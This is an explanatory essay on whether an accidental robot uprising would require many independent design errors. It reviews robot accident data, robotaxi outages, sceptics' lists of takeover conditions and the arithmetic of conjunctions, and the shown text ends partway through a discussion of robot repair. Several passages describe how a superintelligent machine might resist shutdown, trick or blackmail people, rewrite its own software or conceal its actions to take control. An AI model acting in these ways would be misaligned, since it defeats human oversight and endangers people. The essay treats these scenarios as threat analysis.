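# Would an accidental robot uprising require many independent design errors?

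## What an accidental robot uprising would be

A robot uprising is an event in which many robots, or the AI systems that run them, act against people and people cannot stop them. The idea is as old as the word "robot", which Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced to science fiction. In the play, manufactured servants revolt and kill most of humanity. An uprising would be accidental if no designer, owner or attacker intended it.

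Some roboticists and sceptics argue that an accidental robot uprising could happen, but only if many separate design errors occurred together. They consider this combination very improbable because each error is unlikely and the errors are independent. (This argument is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom puts it in exactly these words.) A design error here is a mistake or omission in how people specify, build, train or test a system.

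The answer depends largely on what counts as an uprising. People use "robot uprising", half jokingly, for almost any story in which a robot hurts someone, grouping together events with very different causes.

### Single accidents, fleet failures and uprisings

Robots already kill people, at a low and fairly steady rate. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany killed a 22-year-old worker who was setting it up. The law professor Ryan Calo told Popular Science, in *You Shouldn’t Be Afraid Of That Killer Volkswagen Robot*, that industrial robots kill about one person a year in the United States. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. There were 19 in the first half of that period and 22 in the second, although annual installations of industrial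 robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. Layne found the cases by looking for words such as "robot" and "driverless" in short accident descriptions, so some deaths may be missing.

In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. In 24, the accident happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Calo explains that industrial robots repeat the same motion and generally cannot tell what they are working with, which is why factories mark out zones that people must stay out of.

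Injuries are more common than deaths, and most are minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, about 54 a year. About 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work, and the yearly number of claims fell by about half over the period.

A fault in a single machine can be catastrophic without being an uprising. *On Robots Killing People*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, describes a robotic anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, possibly because of a software failure.

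A fleet failure is a different event, in which many robots go wrong at once but none is working towards anything that people oppose. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported people stuck for nearly two hours. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published a hundred days later, the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a built-in safety response of stopping on the spot. Baidu had still not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so this explanation rests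 on press accounts.

San Francisco has had similar but milder incidents. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across the city, and cars from Waymo's fleet, which numbered 800 to 1,000, blocked roads and held up emergency vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

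If the press account of Wuhan is right, the cars there did roughly what their engineers had designed them to do. Stopping is a sensible response for one confused car, but the same rule creates a hazard when a hundred cars stop together on elevated roads.

An uprising requires an aim, which neither the factory deaths nor the stalled taxis involved. Here, a system pursues an aim when it selects actions for the outcome they lead to and tries another way when something blocks the first one. This doesn't imply consciousness or feeling. A stalled taxi does nothing to prevent a police officer from getting the passenger out, and a jammed robot arm does nothing to keep its power on. But if people try to stop a system from pursuing its aim, their attempts are one more obstacle to that aim, and a capable enough system may find a way round them. In an uprising, many machines, or the AI behind them, do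 this successfully.

So the figure of one or two deaths a year is reassuring about factory robots, but it is poor evidence for or against the possibility of an uprising. In the same interview, Calo suggested that the accidents to watch for in future would come from robots whose behaviour surprises their own programmers, and that the victims would be less likely to have made a mistake.

### Accident, misuse and malice

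Deliberate misuse means a person using robots or AI to cause harm on purpose. A criminal who takes over a fleet of delivery robots and drives them into a crowd is misusing them, even though the scene might look like a revolt. So is someone who gets a robot's AI to do harm by disguising the request as an innocent one. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built a test for this with hundreds of disguised prompts. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of the attacks, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model.

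Whether harm counts as an accident or misuse depends on whether anyone intended it, regardless of who is to blame. A manager who switches off a safety sensor to speed up production may be grossly negligent, but if nobody meant any harm, a resulting death is an accident. Some cases involve both, as when a person deliberately sets an AI system a mildly harmful task and the system does something far worse that the person never wanted. Anyone estimating the chance of an accidental uprising has to decide whether to count such cases as accidents or misuse.

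The danger does not depend on malice. Čapek's robots rebel in anger, and much popular scepticism amounts to the fair observation that real machines do not get angry. Layne describes the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker. The arm had no way to detect that he was there. It carried on working, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

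A more capable system could detect people and still harm them because its aim gave their safety no weight. Stephen Hawking compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. The underlying fault is usually called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its designers did not intend. An accidental uprising would be misalignment in systems that control enough machinery, or have enough other influence, that people cannot stop them.

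### What controls a robot

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes how a traditional industrial robot works. Sensors measure where the arm is and what is near it, and a computer uses those signals to control the arm and its tool. A worker programs the task in advance, typically with a handheld control unit, and the movements are predictable as long as the parts and the surroundings stay the same.

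Newer robots put large AI models inside that loop. Many of these are foundation models, which a company trains on broad data and then reuses in many products. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoid robots run on two models. One makes a plan, and the other, a vision-language-action model, uses camera images and language to turn the plan into low-level commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, describes such layered designs as a state-of-the-art approach.

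*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) shows how the parts fit together in DeepMind's own system, using the example of a humanoid asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. For jobs with several steps, the planning model observes the room, works out the order of the steps, hands each one to the action model and tracks progress on video. If a step fails, the system corrects itself and tries again. This already counts as pursuing an aim in the thin sense given above, and the aim is useful and harmless.

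A planner can send quite simple instructions to a robot's body. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a research system in which the planner produces a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the robot's joints, a gripper setting and a duration. A separate stage fills in the continuous motion.

One planning model can also direct many robots. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call DeepMind's planning model a "high-level brain" that can hand movement over to any lower-level action model, and it can coordinate robots of different types on a shared job. Parada adds that a smaller version of the action model adapts to a new two-armed robot after a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The definition of an uprising includes "the AI systems that run them" because the fault might lie in a single model that runs many machines.

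The link to the manufacturer also matters for safety. Companies change the software of machines already in use, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut, and some robots also rely on remote servers or remote staff while they work. Wuhan is an example of what can happen when that link breaks. A draft Chinese national standard, finished in June 2026, would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection without relying on remote assistance.

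The other is the emergency stop, which on a factory machine is usually a physical device. A commenter on Schneier and Ottenheimer's essay, who used to write software for industrial machinery, recalled that every safety switch fed into the main power relay, so tripping any one cut the power immediately. Newer robots add stops that the AI triggers. Hansen and Xu report that their planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear.

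The relay works whatever the software is doing, provided someone can reach the button. A stop that the planning model triggers is a good safeguard against a clumsy arm, but a poor one if the planning model itself is faulty. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone, and a taxi that halts on an overpass strands its passenger there.

### Some terms from probability

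The sceptics' argument is at bottom about how chances combine, and it takes four terms to state it properly.

A *conjunction* is an event that happens only if all of several conditions hold. Rolling two sixes with two dice is a conjunction, with a chance of 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. Conjunctions quickly become less likely as conditions are added, so rolling four sixes with four dice has a chance of only 1 in 1,296.

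A *disjunction* is an event that happens if any one of several conditions holds. Rolling at least one six with two dice is a disjunction. Of the 36 equally likely results, 25 contain no six and the other 11 contain at least one, so the chance is 11 in 36. This is eleven times the chance of rolling two sixes, because only one of the dice has to show a six.

Two events are *independent* if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. For example, rolling a six on the red die does not change the chance of rolling a six on the blue one, which is why we could multiply 1/6 by 1/6 to get the probability of two sixes.

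*Conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. It is needed to work out how often two events happen together when they aren't independent. Suppose two smoke alarms share a battery that is flat on 1 day in 100, and nothing else ever silences either alarm. Each alarm is then silent on 1 day in 100. If one is silent, the battery must be flat, so the conditional probability that the other is silent is 1. Both are therefore silent on 1 day in 100. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100, as if the failures were independent, would give 1 day in 10,000, which is a hundred times too low.

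The rule that covers both examples is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where P stands for "the probability of". For dice, P(B given A) is the same as plain P(B). For the alarms it is a hundred times larger.

Sceptics claim that an accidental robot uprising would require many design errors to occur together. For this to be true, each error has to be a *necessary condition*, meaning that no uprising could happen by a route that avoids it. The errors also have to be independent, so that making one doesn't make the others more likely.

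## The argument as roboticists and sceptics have made it

The argument developed in reply to *March of the Machines*, a book published in March 1997 in which Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University in England, predicted that machines would rule over people before long. Sceptics answered that this would take much more than clever machines, and over the following decades several listed the other requirements. Most write of a "takeover" or "domination", which is close enough to an uprising as defined above.

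### Warwick's prediction and the first replies

In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an essay that appeared alongside the book, Warwick (1997) argues that machines will dominate people because they will become far more intelligent. People dominate the earth now, Warwick writes, because they are more intelligent than anything else on it, not because they are stronger or faster. A network that only makes decisions could take over banking and the stock market, but a military network could go further. If a country built an intelligent system to launch missiles automatically when an enemy attacks, the system might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had a similar one.

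Warwick anticipates the objection that people can always switch a machine off. He replies that switching off their own side's defences would leave them exposed, and that nobody could switch off the Internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much. The design error in this story is hard to pinpoint. Handing missiles to an intelligent network is arguably reckless, but the people who do it have a reason, and people can come to depend more on a network without anyone deciding that they should.

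He also rejected the idea that a machine stays predictable because somebody programmed it. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he called this "a complete load of rubbish" and pointed to his department's small wheeled robots, which taught themselves to move around a pen without hitting the walls. One of them then trained another robot, in Buffalo, New York, over the Internet. Warwick admitted that the demonstration was fairly simple, but he thought it critical that robots learn and adapt. He expected machines to match human brains in 20 to 30 years, that is, between 2019 and 2029.

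*In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, reports Warwick's view that machines would turn on people to preserve themselves, a goal that people might give them or that they might evolve. Trading networks are candidates because they already pursue goals and work too fast for people to check. Andrew took the warning seriously but thought a takeover less likely than Warwick suggested, because a breakaway faction of machines would face people and loyal machines working together. He worried about disasters short of a takeover, such as an unforeseen bug in machines that people had come to rely on because they seemed dependable. His example was the "millennium bug", a fault in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and so could not tell 2000 from 1900.

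Colton (2000), writing with the committee of Britain's biggest AI society, was less patient. *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* compared Warwick to an astrologer, who draws on a real science to tell the future. Bryson and Kime argue in *Just Another Artifact* that because people are intelligent and notoriously want power, they assume that any other intelligent thing wants power too. Yet a chess computer can beat almost everyone, even though its program contains nothing about power or human society. Bryson and Kime see the real danger as misuse by the people who control the machines, "either through carelessness or malevolence".

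Bryson and Kime describe a worm that spread across the Internet in the 1980s. Its creator wanted copies running on as many computers as possible, but because of a mistake in the program, it kept copying itself on the same machine until that machine was practically useless. They tell the story to show that the program no more meant to do this than a bomb means to destroy a city. One mistake, copied widely, was also enough to disable many computers around the world, although nothing in the case resembles an uprising.

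### Whitby and Oliver's mistaken choices

Whitby and Oliver (2000) gave the reply closest to the many-errors argument. They hold that a takeover is possible, "but neither inevitable nor probable", and claim that people would first have to make, and enforce, "a relatively large number of clearly mistaken choices". They apply this even to a gentler future in which people gradually hand power to machines because it makes life more comfortable.

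In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby and Oliver argue against Warwick that intelligence does not bring power by itself, since the cleverest people do not rule human societies. They also argue that Warwick leaves out motive. Robots would have to work hard to gain power over people, and Whitby and Oliver see no reason to think that future robots would automatically acquire the wish to dominate. They grant that a malevolent person might program that wish in, but they regard human malevolence as a familiar and separate problem.

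In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, Whitby and Oliver approach prevention as they would crime prevention. A criminal needs a motive, the means and an opportunity, so people should avoid giving machines any of them. The safeguards they consider obvious are fail-safes, "buddy systems", ethical rules in the programming and, perhaps most important, people who have the last word on decisions. They admit that such safeguards "will not be infallible", so they would also monitor how widespread intelligent machines become. They think ubiquity greatly raises the probability of a takeover, though they do not call it a necessary condition.

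An audience member objected that electric motors are everywhere and have not taken over. In a note to the paper, Whitby and Oliver reply that motors are a poor comparison for machines that run software and communicate with one another, because a small extension of what these machines do could quickly become a large one. They end the closing part, *A metaphor*, by advising against connecting machines to the world without good reason and confidence, letting the outcome depend on one type of intelligence, or giving machines a need or desire to compete with people.

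Whitby and Oliver's stated reason for thinking people will choose well is that most of those in power, and to a lesser extent most people, have "the right stuff". They rely on this one reason to expect every safeguard. If it were wrong, and the people in charge were careless, fail-safes and human supervision might well both be missing. So Whitby and Oliver argue that an uprising would require many mistakes, but they do not claim that the mistakes are independent, and their reason for optimism suggests that they are not.

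The social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is the surname) went further and found the idea of a takeover incoherent. Whitby and Oliver set out the reasoning in *The possibility of robot domination*. Besides intelligence, machines would need vast knowledge of the real world, which takes time and energy to acquire. They would need judgement, which relies on analogy and lateral thinking as well as analysis. They would also need to act collectively, which is harder for purely rational agents than for agents with a shared culture. Perri 6 concludes that machines could gain judgement and collective action only by becoming "machine persons", full members of human society. Their rise would then resemble the ordinary ways people gain power and consider it legitimate.

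Whitby and Oliver think this is a powerful argument but not a proof of impossibility, because knowledge that is hard to acquire can still be acquired. On cooperation, they cite computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They take the experiments to suggest that some moral behaviour is entirely rational, so engineers could program it. A later paper by Perri 6, *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), is about more practical matters, including which decisions people should delegate to machines and who is liable for the results.

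### Singer's four conditions

In 2009 the online magazine Slate asked P. W. Singer, an American scholar of security and the author of *Wired for War*, whether the robot revolt in the *Terminator* films could come true. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, replied that four conditions would have to hold:

1. The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
2. They are more intelligent than people but lack good human qualities such as empathy and ethics.
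3. They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
4. People have no useful fail-safes and have lost any means of overriding or shaping what the machines decide.

Singer gives a reason for doubting each. Armies use robots so that machines are destroyed instead of soldiers, and a survival instinct would defeat that purpose. Superhuman intelligence might come eventually but is not certain, and some researchers are working to give machines the sociability that would prevent a revolt. On upkeep, he cites the Global Hawk, a drone that could fly 3,000 miles, search for a target for 24 hours and land by itself, but still needed people to refuel and repair it. He expects a generation that grew up on *Terminator* to see the point of fail-safes, and in TechRadar's *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'* he calls the idea that nobody would try to build any "a bit of a stretch".

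He also repeats a joke among roboticists that the robots' software will crash just as they are about to take over. The joke bears on the many-errors argument, in which each design error is a step towards an uprising, because errors can also make a machine less able to carry one out.

Singer himself raises the main objection to treating his four conditions as independent. He writes that a superintelligent machine would work out how to get round each of them. It could trick or blackmail people into doing what it could not do itself, and it might rewrite its own software. If he is right, the lack of self-repair and the presence of fail-safes would be weaker obstacles to a machine with superior intelligence.

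Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen* reports a slightly different list from an interview with Singer. It leaves out superior intelligence without empathy and adds surprise, meaning that the robots gain their advantages before people notice. Singer thought surprise unlikely at first, because people would meet fairly intelligent robots before very intelligent ones and would push back at each stage, though he allowed that the last stages might go too fast to follow. The fail-safe condition in this list is that people have omitted them. That sounds like a design error, but it could also be deliberate, since Singer says an army might leave out an easy off switch so that Osama bin Laden couldn't disable a robot by reaching round the back. The differences between the two lists suggest that Singer meant them as a guide to the obstacles, not as an exact set of necessary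 conditions.

### Brooks's abilities and Winfield's chain

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that a malevolent AI would need intent, a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. He considered each of these abilities much harder to achieve than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch like a bird, which researchers managed only after such aircraft had existed for more than a century. He thought the abilities would most likely take centuries.

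He used the Roomba to show how far robots still had to go. He thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world, yet it could not tell a person from any other obstacle. He added that no one was really trying to connect a broad understanding of the world to a robot like this. Companies now do so routinely. A DeepMind system, for example, uses one large model to plan and another to control the robot's movements.

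Brooks's list differs in kind from Whitby and Oliver's because items on it, such as dexterous hands, would be engineering achievements rather than mistakes. Engineers are working hard to build them, and customers will pay for them. His argument is therefore about how long robots will take to gain these abilities, and it weakens as robotics advances.

In a 2014 article quoted in Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield, of the University of the West of England, listed the conditions that would together create a problem. People would have to build an AI equivalent to a human, and it would have to understand fully how it works and then improve itself into a superintelligence. That superintelligence would have to start consuming resources, "accidentally or maliciously", and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield judged that the risk, "while not impossible,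 is improbable". Shermer, an American sceptic, argues that all such scenarios depend on a long sequence of contingencies, and that a failure at any point would prevent the catastrophe. He adds that AI has developed slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage.

This is a conjunction in the sense explained earlier, and Shermer is right that it fails if any one condition fails. Its probability depends on how likely each condition is *given the ones before it*, and some of Winfield's conditions are closely related. A reader named Simon pointed this out in a comment under Shermer's column. He wrote that the first two conditions are effectively one, since it would be hard to keep a human-equivalent AI from learning how it works. He also thought that if people produced such an AI by deep learning (training a large network on examples), they might not understand its workings themselves.

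### RAND's requirements for extinction

The most systematic list comes from RAND, an American research institute, which published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

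Nuclear war did not meet the standard, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Disease came closer, though a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred million tons of certain very potent greenhouse gases would make the earth uninhabitable, if an AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

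From these cases the team drew four requirements. The AI would have to

- adopt human extinction as an objective;
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough;
- keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI would fail if any one of the conditions on its list were missing. None of the other authors states as clearly that every condition on a list is necessary.

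Vermeer then writes that none of the extinction scenarios "could happen by accident", but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". These remarks are consistent because the AI could intend something its builders did not. Extinction would not happen by accident in Vermeer's sense, because an AI would have to work towards it persistently and against great obstacles. If the people who built the AI did not intend this, the event would still be accidental in the sense used here.

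The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives the report's findings a different emphasis. According to its summary, AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself at present, but could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. All three are human actions, and the first is deliberate misuse.

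Extinction is also much harder to achieve than an uprising. Machines could defeat people and leave most of them alive, which is roughly what Warwick predicted. Vermeer explains that an AI would have to survive without human support because it would still need to finish killing people after society had begun to collapse. A takeover that stopped earlier might not require that ability. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that an AI that first gained control of a population could then kill it easily and would have no need to hurry. If so, most of the difficulty lies in gaining control, which RAND's team did not study as an end in itself.

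### How the lists differ

Set side by side, the lists have less in common than their shared conclusion suggests.

| Author | Abilities the machines would need | Motive | Failed safeguards or control of outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perri 6 | Real-world knowledge, judgement, collective action | Not listed | Not listed |
| Singer | Superhuman intelligence without empathy; self-repair and reproduction | Survival instinct or will to power | No useful fail-safes |
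| Brooks | Understanding of the world and of people; dexterity | Intent | Not listed |
| Winfield | Human-level intelligence, self-understanding, self-improvement | Starts to consume resources | People fail to pull the plug |
| Vermeer | Persuasion and concealment; survival without people | Extinction as an objective | Control of key physical systems |

Most of the entries are abilities that engineers would have to invent and would mostly regard as achievements. Every list except Perri 6's includes some kind of motive, and Winfield and Vermeer both allow that it might arise unintentionally. The smallest group is missing safeguards, which look most like design errors. None of these authors gives a probability for any single condition or claims that the conditions are independent.

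### The argument in five premises

Combined, these pieces nevertheless make a stronger argument than any of the writers made alone. A sceptic who relies on the need for design errors, rather than on abilities robots lack, does not have to retreat each time someone invents one of those abilities. That sceptic can grant that robots will be strong, clever and numerous, and still maintain that they will not turn on people unless their makers blunder repeatedly. The following reconstruction takes this approach, though nobody discussed here asserts all of it.

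1. An accidental uprising could happen only if several conditions held together, such as a dangerous aim, the power to overcome people, independence from human upkeep and the lack of a working off switch.
2. Each of these conditions would arise only through a design error.
3. Each of the errors is improbable.
4. The errors are independent of one another.
5. There is no other route to an accidental uprising.

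It follows that an accidental uprising is very improbable.

Shermer and Vermeer state the first premise almost outright. The second draws on what Whitby and Oliver say about mistaken choices, and Singer supports it by pointing out that a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of a military robot. Winfield's "improbable" and Singer's "a bit of a stretch" fit the third, though Winfield was judging the whole chain of events rather than each step.

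The idea that the errors would be independent has no such author, and its appeal probably comes from engineering practice. Brooks mentions that a Roomba detects stairs by "triply redundant methods", so it should fall only if all three fail, which is very rare if the failures are independent. But engineers have to design for that independence. When Bryson and Kime recommend that other programs monitor an AI system, they specify programs with "substantially different architectures", and the obvious reason is that programs of the same design may share the same faults.

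Anyone who offers a list of conditions as complete assumes that there is no other route to an uprising. Whitby and Oliver broadly support the argument, but they cast doubt on this premise. In *A metaphor* they write that "no particular mechanism seems to be necessary for a takeover", and they imagine a central intelligence on the Internet with an army of less intelligent robots to do its dirty work.

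If all five premises hold, the arithmetic is powerful. Suppose there are four conditions and the error behind each has a 10% chance of happening. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. A fifth condition at 10%, to match the length of Winfield's chain, would make it 1 in 100,000. The sceptic does not even have to think highly of engineers. Someone who put each of the four errors at 30%, which is a dismal record for any industry, would still arrive at 0.81%, or about 1 in 120.

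Because the sceptic assumes that the errors are independent, the chance of the second is still 10% after supposing that the first has happened. Without that assumption, the chance of all four could be anything from zero to 1 in 10. If there are other routes to an uprising, 1 in 10,000 is only the least that the total chance could be. The 10% is also supposed to be the chance of a mistake. If engineers would create one of the four conditions on purpose, because it made the robots more useful, that condition would be close to certain and the answer would rise to about 1 in 1,000. With two such conditions, it would be about 1 in 100.

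## Which of the required conditions would still be mistakes

The sceptics' lists contain about seven distinct conditions. The machines would need to understand the world and people, have skilled hands, pursue goals, coordinate with one another and keep running without human maintenance. People would have to lack a working off-switch, and the machines would probably need to take them by surprise. Companies are deliberately working towards most of these conditions, so the conditions aren't improbable just because engineering blunders are rare. The sceptics still have a good case in late 2026, but it rests mainly on what robots can't do yet, above all maintain themselves.

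### Understanding and dexterity

Brooks told readers of Robohub in 2014 that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. In 2021, the roboticists Aylett and Vargas also described AI's limits in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon*. They compared a robot interpreting its camera images to a person trying to read a billboard while seeing only individual coloured dots. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not physically move the pieces. Chatbots, they wrote, had no real understanding of language.

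*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports tests in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. In one task, the model had to find a checkmate in one move and then move the piece on the board. Each model had five practice runs per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs. It made no mistakes when adding numbers on an abacus or playing melodies on a toy piano.

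Brooks doubts that language models will ever make good robot brains. In an article by Samuel Greengard, quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, he said that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. Recent rankings are evidence against this view. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system built specially to control robots. Among 21 language models, those that were better at writing code were usually better with robots too (the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means that the two rankings agree exactly). The newest leaders do even better than their coding scores predict, and Playground believes this is because their makers now train them specifically for robots. Language may therefore explain only part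 of their success, but the rest would be due to deliberate effort, not error.

An uprising would surely require robots with some understanding, because a machine that can't tell a person from a sofa can injure people but can't outmanoeuvre them. That understanding is also much of what makes a robot worth buying, so nobody would consider it a design error.

The sceptics were right about hands for longer. *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world* (Krüger and Dolriis, 2018) gave clumsy hands, poor touch and the difficulty of controlling a good hand, even if someone built one, as three of its reasons. In November 2026, humanoids running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success at two working Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网 points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% figure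 covered, how long the trial lasted or how fast the production line ran.

Results on other tasks are more uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same model, reports that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model had managed neither. The robotics company XDOF runs a test of 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra averaged 41.2% on this test, up from 19.6% for a version released two months earlier. Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

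Robots still struggle with ordinary chores. In Artificial Analysis's simulation, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts between them, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Playground reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, and that each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115 in model charges. The company projects that the success rate could rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, but only to about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher projection is based on only three months of progress.

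Experts disagree about how far robots still have to go. Brooks told the Deccan Herald that humanoids won't reach human-level manipulation, partly because nobody has a good way to record and communicate what fingers feel. The roboticist Benjie Holson also used to think that some jobs would require a sense of force. He set 15 household challenges and expected the hardest to take a year or more, but one company completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robot had no force sensors, so when it spread peanut butter, it judged the pressure by watching the knife bend down and crush the bread. Holson cautions that the robot might still fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

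Krüger and Dolriis's final reason was that people might decide not to build such robots. But investors are now putting billions of dollars into humanoids, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents greater dexterity as one of the model's selling points.

An uprising would not always need hands, which matter most for keeping the machines in repair. Cars and drones can do great harm without hands, and robots are best at moving around. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that companies already used self-navigating robots to deliver food, carry goods and inspect remote sites, while most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory. In Artificial Analysis's simulation, every model walked the humanoid to its goal in every navigation run. Brooks's requirement of hands that "could out manipulate people"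 is therefore stricter than an uprising would always need.

### The pursuit of goals

In 2014 Brooks also argued that deep learning does not give a machine intent, overarching goals or wants. A reader of journalist Timothy Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, made a similar point about language models. The reader wrote that Google Maps does not want to get anywhere, because the goal belongs to the user. The reader expected people to build systems that take a user's goal, divide it into smaller goals and carry them out, but argued that even these systems would have no goals of their own.

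Perhaps so, but in the thin sense used here, a machine can pursue a goal whoever owns it. Artificial Analysis's tasks reward a harmless form of goal pursuit. The model receives a one-sentence objective, such as putting all the laundry from a chair into the washing machine, and has to work out the rest. Customers would not buy a home robot that gave up whenever a chair was in the way.

The condition therefore has two parts with very different probabilities. Engineers deliberately build robots to pursue goals. The mistake would be in what the goal included or omitted, for example if it gave no weight to people's safety. How often developers make that mistake, and whether it would also lead a machine to resist being switched off, are separate questions.

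Few robots today pursue goals on their own. Rivière and Denain note that most industrial robots follow a script or a human operator. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, but most have limited autonomy. The $20,000 home robot from the company 1X relies partly on employees who control it remotely, according to the Deccan Herald. 1X uses these sessions to teach the robot new tasks, so it presumably hopes to need fewer of them. The lack of autonomy protects people for now, but companies are spending heavily to make robots more autonomous.

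### Maintenance, energy and supplies

The sceptics' strongest point is that robots depend on people. Aylett and Vargas mention robots that fall downstairs and run out of battery after an hour or two. Brooks's example of an autonomous machine, the Roomba, still needed a person to empty its bin. Greengard describes care homes in Japan that tried out robots over several weeks. Staff found they had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and typically stopped using the robots within a few days.

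More capable machines still need human help. Rivière and Denain describe Vulcan, an Amazon robot arm that picks and stows goods at close to human speed but calls a person when it can't handle an item. Another robot, Stretch, unloads heavy boxes apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

Repair is harder than either of these jobs. The closest tasks in Rivière and Denain's survey are probably assembling furniture and connecting the cables inside a computer. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted the full cable task. In the best furniture demonstration, the robot positioned planks while a person drove in all the screws.

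Robots have improved quickly since then, but a repair is a long sequence of steps, and here the arithmetic of conjunctions favours the sceptics. Suppose a repair has 20 steps, a robot succeeds at each 96% of the time, and one failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the repair is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44,

or less than half. With 99% success at each step it would be about 82%. A robot that notices its errors and tries again would do better, as some now do, though a second attempt is little use once a part has snapped.

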